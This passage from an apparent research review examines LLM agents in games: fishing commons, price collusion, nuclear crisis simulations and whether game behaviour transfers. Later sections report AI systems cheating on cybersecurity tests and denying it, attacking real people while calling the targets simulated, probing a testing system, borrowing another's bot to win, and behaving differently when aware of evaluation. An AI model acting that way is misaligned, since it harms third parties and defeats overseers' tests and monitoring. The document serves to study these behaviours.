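Larger groups face a similar problem when they share a resource that can run out. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, several agents fish in one lake. According to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they choose their catches at the same time, then talk, and continue for up to 12 months unless the fish run out. *Theory of Scene* (2026) states that the lake holds up to 100 units of fish, that the stock remaining after the catch doubles, and that the stock collapses if it falls below 5 units.

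With five agents, a monthly catch of 10 units each leaves 50 units, which grow back to 100. Each agent can keep this up for the whole year and catch 120 units. If each takes 12 instead, the stock falls to 80, then to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month, after an average catch of 32 units per agent. If one agent takes 20 while the others take 10, the lake empties just as fast, and that agent catches at most 60 units, half of what it would have caught if everyone had kept to 10.

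In this example, constant greed hurts even the greedy players, unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A group can therefore fail because its members can't plan, rather than because they are selfish. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models in the original study sustained the resource, and that most failures came from not thinking through the long-term effects of the catch. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that larger commercial models lasted longer. Both findings suggest that GovSim measures capability at least as much as propensity to cooperate.

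A newer version lets the agents make their own laws. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents choose their catches, discuss rules, write them as short computer programs and vote. A law can fine an agent for overfishing, move fish from one agent to another or expel a member. In the harshest setting, fishing can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing a member, but almost never passed them. Refusing to sacrifice a member is at least defensible, though researchers who counted only how long the group survived would score it as a failure to cooperate.

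The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, used social dilemmas described in ordinary language instead of fixed payoffs. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) uses the contest to examine how well agents carry their behaviour over to new situations. This is worth testing separately because in LieCraft, some models that had cooperated defected when the story changed, even though the rules stayed the same.

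### When an agreement harms somebody else

In most of these games, everyone whom the choices affect is also a player. Outside them, two parties can cooperate perfectly and leave a third to pay for it. Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each can charge a high or a low price. Their profits are those of the prisoner's dilemma, with a high price as cooperation and a low price as defection. Adding illustrative figures for the customers changes the picture:

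| Prices | Each shop earns | Customers gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Both low | 1 | 8 | 10 |

A benchmark that measured only the shops' profits, and not the effect on their customers, would score price-fixing as a success. The problem is worse because price-fixing can be robust. If there is at least an even chance of another round, each shop can deter the other from cutting its price by threatening to cut its own permanently. Private messages and binding contracts would help a cartel just as they help honest partners.

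There is some evidence for this worry. Affonso cites research in which simple learning programs that set prices developed collusive strategies without being programmed to. Those programs weren't language models, but *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine language models in a prisoner's dilemma, telling each how similar its partner was to it. Six went from always defecting at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. Two competing shops that used the same model to set their prices might therefore avoid undercutting each other without discussing it, although the experiment didn't involve prices or customers.

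Mukobi and colleagues distinguish cooperation among all players from collusion by some at the expense of others, and leave measuring the difference to future work. A simple start would be to add a party that can't act, such as the customers, and record what happens to it. Harm to an outsider doesn't by itself make an agreement bad. If two firms jointly design a cheaper product, their rivals lose, but customers may gain more than the rivals lose. Researchers can check this by adding up everyone's gains and losses, but they should also report the outsiders' losses separately, because the total would be positive even if two rich companies gained 10 points and a poor town lost 9.

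They would also have to change what counts as defection. The ordinary scoring would treat a model that refuses to fix prices as uncooperative, much as LieCraft counted a gang member who helped the police as a defector.

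## Crisis simulations and the causes of escalation

Two states in a crisis can cooperate by backing down before either starts a war. Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary nuclear powers, and in the best-known study the models escalated in almost every game. The models may be inclined to escalate, but the rules may also reward escalation, or the wording of the scenario may prompt it. A reader can't separate these causes from the transcript of one match, because all three affect every turn.

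### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, a model assesses the situation and predicts its opponent's next move. It then publicly signals what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which need not match the signal. Both sides act at the same time. Payne adapted the menu of 30 actions from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's "escalation ladder". The actions range from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. Each has a value between −95 and 1000, but the models receive only the descriptions.

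The harness shows each model what its opponent signalled and did over the last five turns. If the opponent took a nuclear action far beyond what it had signalled, the harness keeps a reminder of it for longer, and the reminder's strength fades by about 15% a turn. An action at the nuclear level has a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the player chose, and the harness tells only that player that it was an accident. Accidents occurred in 46 turns, and no model disclosed one to its opponent.

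The models wrote about 760,000 words of reasoning according to Payne's summary, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), or 780,000 according to the paper. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled roughly three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude matched 84% of its signals at the lower levels but went beyond them in 70% of its mid-level actions, which Payne describes as building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later.

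The scoring probably exaggerates this pattern. An action counts as matching the signal if it is within 50 points of it, but low actions are about 10 points apart and high ones 100 or more. A model that announced the recall of its ambassador (10) and then made border incursions (50) would count as keeping its word, while one that announced a nuclear threat (350) and then used a single weapon (450) would not. The opponent sees the signal only after both sides have acted, so a false signal can damage or build a reputation but can't mislead the opponent on that turn.

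### What the 95% figure counts

Payne reports that players used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of games. This means that in 20 of the 21 games, at least one player took an action with a value of 450 or more. The exception must be the game in which GPT-5.2 played itself, because neither side went above 125 in 40 turns.

Some actions above 450 don't involve firing a weapon. Those at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, and Payne notes three occasions when a model made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and no nuclear weapon was used later in any of them, the figure would fall to 17 games, or 81%. The count also seems to include accidents. Payne's table of nuclear thresholds lists two all-out nuclear wars for GPT-5.2, but in both cases the model had chosen a lesser action that an accident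 escalated to all-out war. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once.

A count of games with at least one such action is also a poor measure of how often models chose one. Six of the 30 actions have values of 450 or more, so two players choosing at random would take at least one of them in 96% of games that lasted seven turns. Payne counts 28 such actions before the last turn of a game. Even if both players had also taken one on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 choices. The models therefore chose these actions between about 4% and 11% of the time, compared with 20% for random play.

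The 95% figure is also reported with a different meaning. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), gives 95% as the share of scenarios in which models threatened nuclear strikes. In the paper, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, but a player could do that just by announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

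Some news coverage attributed the result to the models' character. Axios published *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* described AI decisions in conflicts as "naturally prone to escalation". Payne's game can't show that the models' character caused the escalation, because its rules and wording also encourage it.

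### What the rules and wording encourage

After each turn, the side that took the more aggressive action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' values, and a lead of five points wins the game. A player who makes a concession when the opponent does not therefore loses territory. Payne finds it alarming that no model chose any of the eight actions that involve giving way, but the models had little reason to choose one under these rules.

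The rules also reward the first use of a nuclear weapon. When calculating territory, the program counts a threat against cities as only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon, and counts the same threat as 850 or 950 afterwards. The models couldn't see these values, but they could see the territory change.

The scenarios add to the pressure. Players read in one that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and in others that backing down will drive away allies. The instructions also describe one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and "intuitive with bravado". Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it wrote about its unpredictability as a tool, but some of those passages repeat the leader's profile almost word for word. The profile doesn't fully explain this, since GPT-5.2 also played that leader and never treated unpredictability as a strategy.

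Payne answers the objection about wording by pointing out that the same scenarios produced very different games. In a crisis over alliances, Claude and Gemini escalated to 850, while two copies of GPT-5.2 stopped at 125. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but the rules and wording could still explain what most of the games had in common.

GPT-5.2's own play also varied too much to fit a fixed temperament or the strategic fingerprints from Payne's earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma. In games without a deadline, it reached 450 only 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six of eight. Payne attributes the change mainly to the deadline. This is plausible, because whoever holds more territory at the deadline wins, and a final attack goes unpunished, as in other games with a known last turn.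 But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, often with higher stakes. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would show how much of the change came from the deadline.

### Secret launches

Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, found that nuclear weapons dominated a simpler game as well. Fifteen models played 54 two-player matches on a small grid, where each side tries to destroy the other's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. A player can launch only after building a silo, collecting 25 units of uranium and finding the enemy base. Nuclear launches decided 46 of the 54 matches (85%), and 78% of the 36 played under the later, more consistent rules. Only the winner launched in each of those 46 matches, so mutual destruction never occurred.

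This could look like a failure of deterrence, but Ricci attributes it largely to the rules. Launches are secret and take effect together at the end of the turn, so the victim gets no warning and can't retaliate. A win is worth 3 points, a draw 1, and a loss or mutual destruction 0. Suppose both players are ready to launch and will agree to a draw if neither does:

| | The opponent launches | The opponent waits |
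|---|---|---|
| You launch | 0 points each | You get 3, the opponent gets 0 |
| You wait | You get 0, the opponent gets 3 | 1 point each |

Launching is never worse than waiting. If the opponent launches, a player gets nothing either way, and if the opponent waits, the player gets 3 points for launching and 1 for waiting. A player that wants points should therefore launch as soon as it can, and both sides will launch together only if they become ready on the same turn.

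Different rules would change this calculation. If the victim could see the launch and always fired back, launching would earn 0 points and waiting would earn 1. If launches stayed secret but each side lost 10 points in mutual destruction, the better choice would depend on the probability *q* that the opponent launches. Launching would earn an average of 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q* points and waiting would earn 1 − *q*, so launching would score higher only when *q* is below one in six.

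Ricci does see one weak sign of the models' own caution in the fact that no losing model launched early as a precaution. This too follows from the rules, because a valid launch wins unless the opponent matches it, so any model that had launched first would have won.

Secrecy explains why there was only one launcher, but not why models preferred the bomb to tanks, even though tanks won in 12 turns on average and the bomb took 19. Ricci suspects that the prompt contributed to the lopsided results, because it sets the destruction of the enemy base as the goal and mentions peace only as a way to force a draw. That might explain why peace was rare, but it doesn't explain the preference for the bomb, since the prompt names both the bomb and tanks as ways to win.

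Only one match ended in peace, and that outcome went against the incentives. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, that it had 25 units of uranium and that GLM should "accept peace for a draw, or face defeat". DeepSeek had only 24. GLM treated the threat as real and accepted, so the bluff earned DeepSeek 1 point when it was probably about to earn 3.

### An experiment with the objective

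League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a wargame between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. At first the AI players set their own goals and avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

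League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives instead of the models' disposition. They contrast this with *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), which blames training text that contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their game differs from Payne's in at least two ways. It began without set goals, and players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson write that they "do not know which change mattered."

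Within their own game, the objective is the most likely cause, because it was the last thing they changed. This doesn't rule out Panda and Reddie's explanation, since the objective could prompt the escalation while the training determines its form. An instruction to settle a border dispute on favourable terms doesn't specify how, and a model trained mostly on text about coercion might be quicker to choose nuclear weapons.

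### How to separate the causes

The basic method is to change one part of a game and keep everything else the same. In Payne's game, the comparisons could look like this:

| What to vary | How | What the result would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Stop giving territory to the more aggressive side, or award points for ending the crisis peacefully | If escalation falls sharply, the scoring was an important cause |
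| Wording | Keep the rules, but remove the leaders' profiles, the warnings about weakness and the word "nuclear" | If escalation changes, the models were responding to the story as well as the incentives |
| Human players | Give people the same text, menu and deadlines | If people escalate as often, the result isn't peculiar to AI |
| Other models | Run newer models, and simple programs that only try to gain territory | If they differ under identical conditions, the choice of player matters |

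Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors, such as an objective that makes only some models escalate. Two sets of rules, two wordings and four kinds of player make 16 combinations. Playing each 20 times would take 320 games, about fifteen times as many as Payne ran.

Researchers have made some of these comparisons in other settings. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about crises, asking each question five times. The models recommended one of five responses, from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

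Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use. The share also varied with the country the model was advising, from 10% for the United States to 31% for North Korea. Telling the model that the state's survival was at stake and raising the option of a nuclear strike increased the share by at most 8 percentage points. The country therefore mattered more than this added text, though the differences between countries may partly reflect their real nuclear policies. The questions had no scoring rules, so they can't show how much incentives matter.

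The answers also changed when the questions were repeated. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The low rate of nuclear use in this benchmark doesn't contradict Payne's 95%, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both. Games in Payne's study average about 31 choices, and if each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, nearly half of games would include at least one.

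*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) isolates the effect of language by giving nine models the same position after the same nine rounds, in a game where launching was always the best move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. The study presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. Calling something a game can therefore change what a model is willing to do, which matters for every simulation described here.

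Fewer studies compare models with people. Payne cites an earlier study in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. This is some evidence that models and people behave differently, but neither Payne's own game nor Ricci's has human results.

Evidence also suggests that users can reduce escalation without retraining a model. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused the design of an earlier wargame and demonstrated two simple, non-technical interventions that controlled the models' tendency to escalate. How people set up a model can make it look warlike or restrained, as with the aggressive prompts in Diplomacy.

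### The bombing of Toulouse

A single dramatic match can seem to reveal a model's character. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes an agent playing Civilization VI, a strategy game with several routes to victory, including science, conquest, diplomacy and culture. The agent had a strong economy and was close to a diplomatic victory, but French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns. The agent noticed too late, and all its peaceful countermeasures failed. On turn 305, it destroyed Toulouse with two nuclear devices, but France still won by a different route.

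The agent may have been too willing to use nuclear weapons. But bombing a city is also an ordinary part of play under the game's rules, and many people would bomb Toulouse to avoid losing. The harness probably contributed too, because the agent saw only the map information it requested and could easily miss a slow change that a person would notice on the screen. The developer describes the peaceful countermeasures as "broken", so some of the software may not have worked.

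*CivBench* (2026), a later paper on the same system, supports the explanation based on missed information. It reports that across 23 games with models from four families, agents consistently monitored the game too little and failed to follow through on their plans. Poor monitoring is therefore a likely reason the agent ended up in such a desperate position, but it does not necessarily explain why the agent chose the bomb. Researchers could test that choice by repairing the peaceful options and replaying the game many times from shortly before the attack. If the agent still bombed Toulouse in most replays, its own preferences would be a more convincing explanation.

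### Why run these simulations at all

The best argument for crisis simulations is that they let researchers study nuclear escalation without risking a war. Militaries used wargames for this purpose long before language models existed. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), a 1983 American game called Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that shocked the participants and helped turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Researchers can also run simulations with AI players thousands of times, which is impractical with senior officials. These simulations can expose a dangerous combination of rules and instructions before anyone relies on a similar system.

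Finding such a combination doesn't show how likely it is to occur. Payne chose the scenarios to put the players under pressure, so the share of games that turned nuclear depends partly on that choice. Different scenarios can produce calmer outcomes. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and coercive bargaining.

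The models' role in these games is also unrealistic. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to hand these decisions to language models. A model is more likely to summarise intelligence or suggest options to an official, who may reject its advice. Testing the effect of this advice would require games in which people make the decisions, some with a model's advice and some without.

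## Whether behaviour in games carries over to other settings

A model that escalates in Payne's game is worrying mainly if it would also give rash advice in a real crisis. Most game studies matter only if a skill or tendency transfers in this way from the game to another setting.

Showing that a skill carries over from a game takes different evidence from showing that a tendency does. To show that training on Diplomacy makes a model better at customer support, researchers can train a model on the game and test it on support tasks before and after. They also need to compare it with a second copy that gets the same amount of training on something else. To show that models that lie in Diplomacy also lie to customers, researchers have to give the same models a reason to lie and a free choice about whether to do so in both settings, then check whether the models that lie more in one also lie more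 in the other.

### From Diplomacy to customer support

The best-known claim that skill carries over comes from Good Start Labs, a company that sells game-based training data. It trained Qwen3-235B, the Alibaba model that came seventh in the 2025 Diplomacy ranking, on thousands of rounds of Diplomacy. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's decisions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Duffy (2026), in *We Trained an AI on a Board Game*, reports that the trained model did over 10% better on other games, such as the card game Hanabi and the word game Wordle. It also improved on Tau2, a benchmark of customer support conversations, and on AssetOpsBench, IBM's benchmark for monitoring and maintaining industrial equipment.

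Duffy is the company's chief executive, so the result also serves as advertising. The free part of the article gives neither the starting scores nor the size of the gains on the two work benchmarks. Without a starting score, the 10% could mean a rise from 20 points to 22 or from 80 to 88, and a two-point rise on a test of 100 questions could easily be luck.

Duffy's explanation is that Diplomacy trains a model to track context, cope with shifting priorities and communicate strategically, all of which customer support requires. That is plausible, but the model may just have learned to read carefully and follow a format, which would probably help on almost any benchmark for agents. A Diplomacy player has to read a very long prompt and answer in an exact notation, and untrained models got 6% to 14% of their orders wrong. This would still be useful transfer, but plenty of tasks other than games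 could teach the same skills. Training another copy of Qwen for just as long on a different task, such as working with spreadsheets, would show whether Diplomacy has any additional benefit.

### Other studies of training on games

Independent studies have also found gains. *Play to Generalize* (2025) used simple arcade-style games such as Snake to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text. The model got better at Atari games it had never trained on and at mathematics questions, without losing its general visual abilities. Training on two games together helped more than training on either alone.

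Training on Snake surprisingly improves models' mathematics, but there is some reason to doubt that skill at the game is what carries over. *REASONING GYM* (2025) trained separate models on different categories of puzzle and tested each on categories it hadn't been trained on.

| Training category | Gains in other categories |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra +29.1%, geometry +22.3% |
| Games | Algebra +21.8%, cognition +13.1% |
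| Logic | Cognition +13.3%, graph reasoning +9.1% |

The model trained on games stopped improving at them early and remained poor at them, yet its algebra improved a lot. *REASONING GYM* suggests that it had learned to satisfy several constraints at once. But it barely learned the games, so it can't have had much skill at them to carry over. The training may have taught it something more general, such as working on a problem for longer before answering. Training on algorithmic puzzles also improved algebra more than training on games did.

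*GlyphBench* (2026) has a better design for testing whether training on games improves reasoning elsewhere. It trained one model on 100 game tasks at once, then compared it with the original model and with copies trained on mathematics or on code. Good Start Labs' result needs controls like these mathematics and code copies. On 31 types of reasoning problem from outside the games, the gains from game training extended across several forms of reasoning.

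Whether skills carry over also depends on what the training rewards. *STRATAGEM* (2026) points out that a reward for winning alone doesn't distinguish reasoning that would work elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. A Diplomacy model might learn, for example, that its training opponents believe every offer of a truce. *STRATAGEM* therefore gives extra weight to games in which the model's reasoning is abstract and doesn't depend on the particular game. With this change, training on games substantially improved performance in mathematics, general reasoning and programming, with the largest gains in competition mathematics. The result supports using games as training material, but the reward for abstract reasoning probably explains some of the improvement.

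All four studies found some transfer, though the early plateau in *REASONING GYM* comes close to a negative result. These findings may overstate how reliably games help, because researchers who find no transfer have less to publish. Most of the tests also used puzzles, mathematics or code, which are very different from tasks such as helping an angry customer whose flight was cancelled.

### Predicting one score from another

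Even if no model is trained on a game, the game can be a useful test if models that do well in it also do well elsewhere. StarSkirmish, run by Kai McPheeters, is one attempt at such a test. Each model has an hour to write a program, or bot, that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight in real time. The bot then plays against human-written bots. In *StarSkirmish Bench*, McPheeters (2026) reported that models' results correlated strongly with their scores on four public coding benchmarks.

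Three weeks later, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) reported new scores that had a correlation of only 0.26 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely reported measure of general ability. The scores also tracked a coding benchmark less closely than before. They still tracked two less prominent tests, one of olympiad programming problems in C++ and one of unusual machine-learning tasks. McPheeters suggests that companies now tune their models for the famous benchmarks, which makes scores on them less informative.

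That may be right, but the new version also tested different models, in different harnesses and at higher reasoning effort. It covered only nine models, so a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance, and the true correlation with the general index could be close to zero or quite strong. The link with olympiad problems is easier to believe because both tests involve writing difficult C++ programs, but that shared skill could explain the link even if StarCraft doesn't measure strategic ability.

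### Lies that the rules allow

Tendencies are harder to study than skills, because a lie in a game is often a legitimate move. Diplomacy players know that the others may lie, and have agreed to play on those terms. A customer who asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable has not agreed to be lied to. A model that has learned this difference could deceive every rival in Diplomacy without ever misleading a customer.

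The main argument that behaviour in games could carry over is that the same parameters produce both a model's Diplomacy messages and its answers to customers, so the same training may have shaped both. If that training rewarded the model for reaching its goals by whatever means worked, it could lie in either setting. Training on games adds to the concern. A model that earns a reward after making a false promise becomes slightly more likely to make another, and this change may not be limited to Diplomacy. A benchmark that measures how well an agent handles support calls might not detect such a change.

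The disagreement is about what the model has learned. "Promise falsely when it helps you win" and "promise falsely when it helps you win and the rules allow it" produce identical play in Diplomacy, where the rules allow false promises. Researchers can tell which one a model has learned only by testing it where lying would help it but isn't allowed.

LieCraft supports the objection, since the same models defected at very different rates in different stories. A tendency that doesn't carry over reliably between two games is unlikely to carry over reliably from a game to an office. But the objection also depends on a model being able to tell when it is playing, and an incident in July 2026 casts doubt on that.

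The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag challenge, a contest popular among security specialists in which the player breaks into a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

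*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the most serious act, an attempted attack on real people through the software supply chain. The researchers rebuilt the situation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated too, on grounds that didn't support that conclusion. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

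Their advice is sound for harmful actions that nobody authorised. It applies less well to a bluff in Diplomacy, which the rules allow. The incident doesn't show that models that bluff more also lie more to customers, but it does undermine the idea that a model's behaviour in a game will be confined to the game, because a model can mistake the real world for part of it.

No published study appears to have measured the honesty of the same models both in games and in ordinary work, which would settle the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has been tested in both settings, but in separate studies. It nearly always defected in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round dilemmas, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it would sabotage safety research while working as an assistant in a simulated AI laboratory. But defecting for points is too different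 from sabotaging an employer for the results to be compared, and one model is not enough to show a correlation.

### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It is a problem only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term evaluation invariance for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. A perfectly invariant model could suspect a test every time and still be a reliable test subject.

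In some tests, it is now very common for models to suspect that they are being evaluated. In December 2026 the UK institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, on its pre-release tests of new models. It reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored.

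Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure, the share of transcripts in which the model's internal activity connected the idea of a test to an actual choice. That share was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. Readers need that information to correct the results.

A small calculation shows how much could be hidden. Let *p* be the share of runs in which a model believes it is in a test, *a* its rate of lying in those runs, and *b* its rate in the others. The researchers observe

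*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

If *p* is 96%, *a* is 1% and *b* is 20%, the observed rate is about 1.8%. The model would look honest but would lie in a fifth of similar situations outside the laboratory. The Mythos figure isn't quite *p*, since considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. Researchers could try to estimate *b* from the runs in which the model never mentions a test, but it may suspect one in some of those runs without saying so. The overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that a Mythos model has shown test-aware behaviour with no sign of that awareness in its written reasoning.

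A model playing Diplomacy may recognise both that it is in a game and that its honesty is being tested. Recognising the game may lead it to backstab, because much of what people write about Diplomacy concerns backstabbing and the model may imitate the players it has read about. But recognising the test gives it a reason to behave well. Its rate of lying in Diplomacy could therefore be higher or lower than in ordinary work, and the games alone can't show which.

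### Games that the model has read about

Published strategy advice makes a model's skill and tendencies harder to measure. In Diplomacy, a model may open well as France because it has memorized a recommended opening, in which case it would play worse on an unfamiliar map. It may also attack an ally because players advise that winning eventually requires it, and the attack would then be only weak evidence of how the model treats partners in general.

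Researchers can check for this by changing the game a little at a time.

| Version | What changes from the row above | What a change in play would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Diplomacy | – | – |
| New names | Powers and provinces have invented names | The model relied on what it had read about France or Burgundy |
| New story | Armies become repair crews, and supply centres become depots they maintain | Its behaviour depended on the theme of war |
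| New map | Provinces connect differently | It relied on memorised openings and positions |

In the first three versions, every legal order has an exact counterpart in the others, so the best strategy is the same. If a model keeps far more of its promises as the manager of repair crews than as the ruler of France, the payoffs can't be the reason. Results on the new map are harder to interpret because it might be easier or more difficult than the old one. A program that calculates moves and was not trained on text could play both maps as a baseline.

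A capable model may recognise a renamed version of Diplomacy from its seven players, 34 centres and support orders, much as one model recognised existing games from screenshots. Researchers can ask the model after the match which game it was reminded of. Entirely new games mostly avoid this problem, but there are no records of human play to compare with.

### The StarCraft bot that somebody else wrote

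Sometimes a model does something in a game that the researchers never planned to measure. On Friday 2 October 2026, bots written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude were playing each other and Pluto, a human-written bot, in a live StarSkirmish tournament. Astra was struggling, and it downloaded and ran Stardust, one of the strongest StarCraft bots, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020. The organiser, McPheeters, announced in a post that Astra would return to its earlier code so that it would not be "contaminated", and let it continue. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft* (2026) quotes the post.

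IT之家's *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that McPheeters said a few hours later that the repaired bot could beat top entrants. According to Slashdot, by Sunday McPheeters was asking whether Astra could avoid a record of 0–1000, and two hours later answered that it could not. These accounts are hard to reconcile, but both may be true because the posts don't name the opponent.

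The score alone would have been misleading. Stardust defines a score of 100 on the scale that McPheeters had published six days earlier for the StarSkirmish benchmark. If nobody had looked at the code, a bot that just ran Stardust could have scored about 100 and made it look as if Astra could write a champion bot in an hour. In the October benchmark, Astra's own bots won only 7% of their games against Stardust and two other leading human-written bots.

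Astra's borrowing of a bot is also evidence of how it tends to behave. In one respect it is better evidence than the lies of a model assigned to play the Demon in Blood on the Clocktower, because there is no sign that anyone told Astra to borrow a bot. But one incident can't show how often Astra would do this, or why. Kotzer's (2026) headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft*, attributes the behaviour to frustration, which is a guess about the model's state of mind. Astra's private reasoning from just before the download would be better evidence of why it acted as it did.

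IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) notes that people disagreed about whether Astra's use of Stardust was cheating or problem-solving. The answer depends on Astra's instructions. If the organiser told it to write its own bot, running Stardust broke the rules. If the instruction was to enter the strongest bot it could, using public code was a reasonable reading, since programmers often reuse each other's work. The September description of the benchmark says that each model "writes" a bot and is given three demonstration bots to read. It doesn't mention a ban on outside code, but it also doesn't cover the live tournament. Most people entering a programming contest would still assume that they couldn't submit the reigning champion's program, so at the least Astra missed or ignored an unstated rule. It also matters whether Astra announced the switch to Stardust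 or passed the bot off as its own.

The October version of the benchmark turned off web search and all other internet access. McPheeters gives no reason, but the change makes the scores more trustworthy. It also means the benchmark can no longer show whether a model would download somebody else's bot. Separate unranked runs could test this by leaving the internet on, clearly banning such downloads and recording which models break the ban.

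Models take similar shortcuts outside games. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a UK AISI study cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. In another case UK AISI describes, a mistake in the set-up had made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. These cases suggest that the StarCraft incident reflects a wider tendency to get round a task's limits when legitimate methods are failing. They are weaker evidence about customer support, where the model isn't trying to pass a test.

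Astra was the strongest player in the September 2026 Diplomacy chart without needing to lie, but a few weeks later it was running somebody else's program in StarCraft. Keeping promises to rivals and staying within the limits of a task may be separate tendencies that need separate tests.

### A test of whether honesty transfers

Researchers could use a simple sale to test whether honesty carries over between settings. An agent is selling an item it knows is defective, and the buyer asks whether anything is wrong with it. If the agent admits the defect, the buyer pays 6. If it denies the defect, the buyer pays 10, but one time in five the buyer finds out and gets a full refund. Lying earns 8 on average (0.8 × 10), which is more than the truth earns, but an honest agent still makes a sale.

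In the game version, the agent is a merchant selling magic lamps for points. In the work version, it is a sales assistant for a shop that repairs and resells laptops, and the sums are the shop's takings in tens of pounds. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the harness, the length of the prompt and the chance of discovery. Both prompts ask the agent to earn as much as it can, and neither mentions lying. A second pair of prompts would forbid false statements, to show how much an explicit ban matters. The buyer is always a program, so nobody loses money.

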